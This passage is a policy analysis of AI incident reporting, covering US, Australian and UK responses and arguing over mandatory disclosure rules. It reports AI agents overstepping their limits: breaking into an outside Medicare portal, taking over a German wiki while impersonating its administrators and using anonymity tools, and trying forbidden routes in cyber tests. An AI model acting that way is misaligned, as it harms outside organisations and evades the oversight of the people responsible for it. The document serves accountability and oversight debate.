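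Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in September. A 9 September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also raised an incident in which agents took over an abandoned German wiki. It mentioned signs that the agents had tried to impersonate the site's administrators and had used anonymity tools. No findings from the Senate inquiry seem to have been published by the end of November. Separately, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber and AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would have no regulatory powers, but it could establish what happened without a developer's invitation.

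**Australia.** The joint select committee that questioned Kwon has a wider remit, including copyright and data centres, and does not appear to have published a final report. The government has completed its own rapid review, and on 10 November ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

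The review recommended that the Australian government "consider" requiring incident reporting, so press reports that Australia "will require" it go slightly too far. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that ministers have since said they want the law to require rapid disclosure, among other duties. They plan to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties over the Medicare breach.

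**United Kingdom.** On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", Infosecurity Magazine reports. The amendments would also ensure that someone can properly review serious AI incidents. The government was still working out many details. Narayan linked the changes to risks in essential services, so the reporting duty might fall on a hospital or power company whose systems an agent reaches, rather than on the developer testing the agent.

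### Should developers have to report?

In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the agency's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange between developers, researchers and governments, meant to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has occurred. It is usually one-way and supports oversight.

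The Forum runs an information-sharing channel for its members and takes no part in compulsory reporting. The channel covers weaknesses in models, threats against models and dangerous capabilities. As of May, an agent's attack on an outsider didn't clearly fit any of these categories.

The main argument for compulsory reporting to one authority is that victims often can't find out what happened on their own, and developers choose when to tell them. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

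Under that arrangement, OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki incident for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). It acknowledged the incident a day after outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then promised disclosure rules, and by 18 September it had set itself deadlines of six business days for incidents ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. The deadlines are an improvement, but OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready to disclose.

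A single authority could also connect cases such as those at Irregular. It would know whom to contact, whereas OpenAI's message to Services Australia sat in a public inbox. The voluntary US practices already invite developers to report near-misses, but those with the most embarrassing near-misses have the least reason to do so.

Before the break-ins, a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and potential incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic now both say they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon's reason, that it would set "clear expectations", is believable because OpenAI had to come up with its own over the preceding month.

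Reporting rules should probably treat unauthorised access to an outside system differently from near-misses, because the authority could otherwise receive more reports than it can handle. OpenAI's review of past incidents covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Agents in cyber tests constantly try forbidden routes, and if every blocked attempt counted as a near-miss, the authority could easily overlook the serious ones. A developer could report any unauthorised access within 72 hours, and send near-misses in a regular summary unless another organisation faces the same danger.

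Developers also worry about lawsuits, with some reason. A near-miss report is strong evidence that the company could foresee the next accident, which a negligence claimant needs to prove. Companies might respond by investigating less or by writing reports with no useful detail.

Australia's review suggests protecting disclosures by developers and others, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules that restrict how agencies use information about cyber incidents. This seems reasonable for the disclosure itself, but extending the protection to the underlying logs would be unfair to victims, because a developer could then keep the best evidence from them by reporting promptly.

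The definitions are the hardest part. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the rules' success will depend on which organisations they cover and how they define "frontier" and an incident. Australia's review uses the term "misaligned behaviour", which is too broad because it could include a chatbot that lies to a user. State laws that mostly require deaths or injuries are too narrow and would probably miss the Medicare breach. The US definition of a control incident would fit that breach well, but a law would need to replace the word "significant" with something more precise. Unauthorised access to a computer outside the test would be a usable minimum, since a developer can check for it without deciding what the model intended.

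A short first notice followed by updates, as the EU's Code provides, would let a victim fix the vulnerability while the developer continues to investigate. The Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but OpenAI's 30 days of checking are a good reason to give that warning little weight. Kwon himself concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

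The Forum is more convincing when it warns that sharing information shouldn't accidentally trigger a reporting duty. A developer should be able to tell its rivals about a suspicious setting in a shared test environment before lawyers have decided whether it is a reportable event. The Forum is also right that a duty to report can't replace the ability to respond. Services Australia took four days from opening OpenAI's email to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and it might have acted no faster on a statutory notice sent to the same inbox.

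Swaelens adds that a reporting duty must come with live oversight of agents, or the reports will keep arriving months late. An authority could require developers to search their test records at fixed intervals, so that a company couldn't avoid the duty by never checking them.

Reports to an authority may also stay secret. While Services Australia was still investigating, its chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". A government whose systems an agent has entered may want secrecy as much as the developer does. The duty to tell the affected organisation should therefore be separate from the duty to tell the government, and should not depend on the government's permission.
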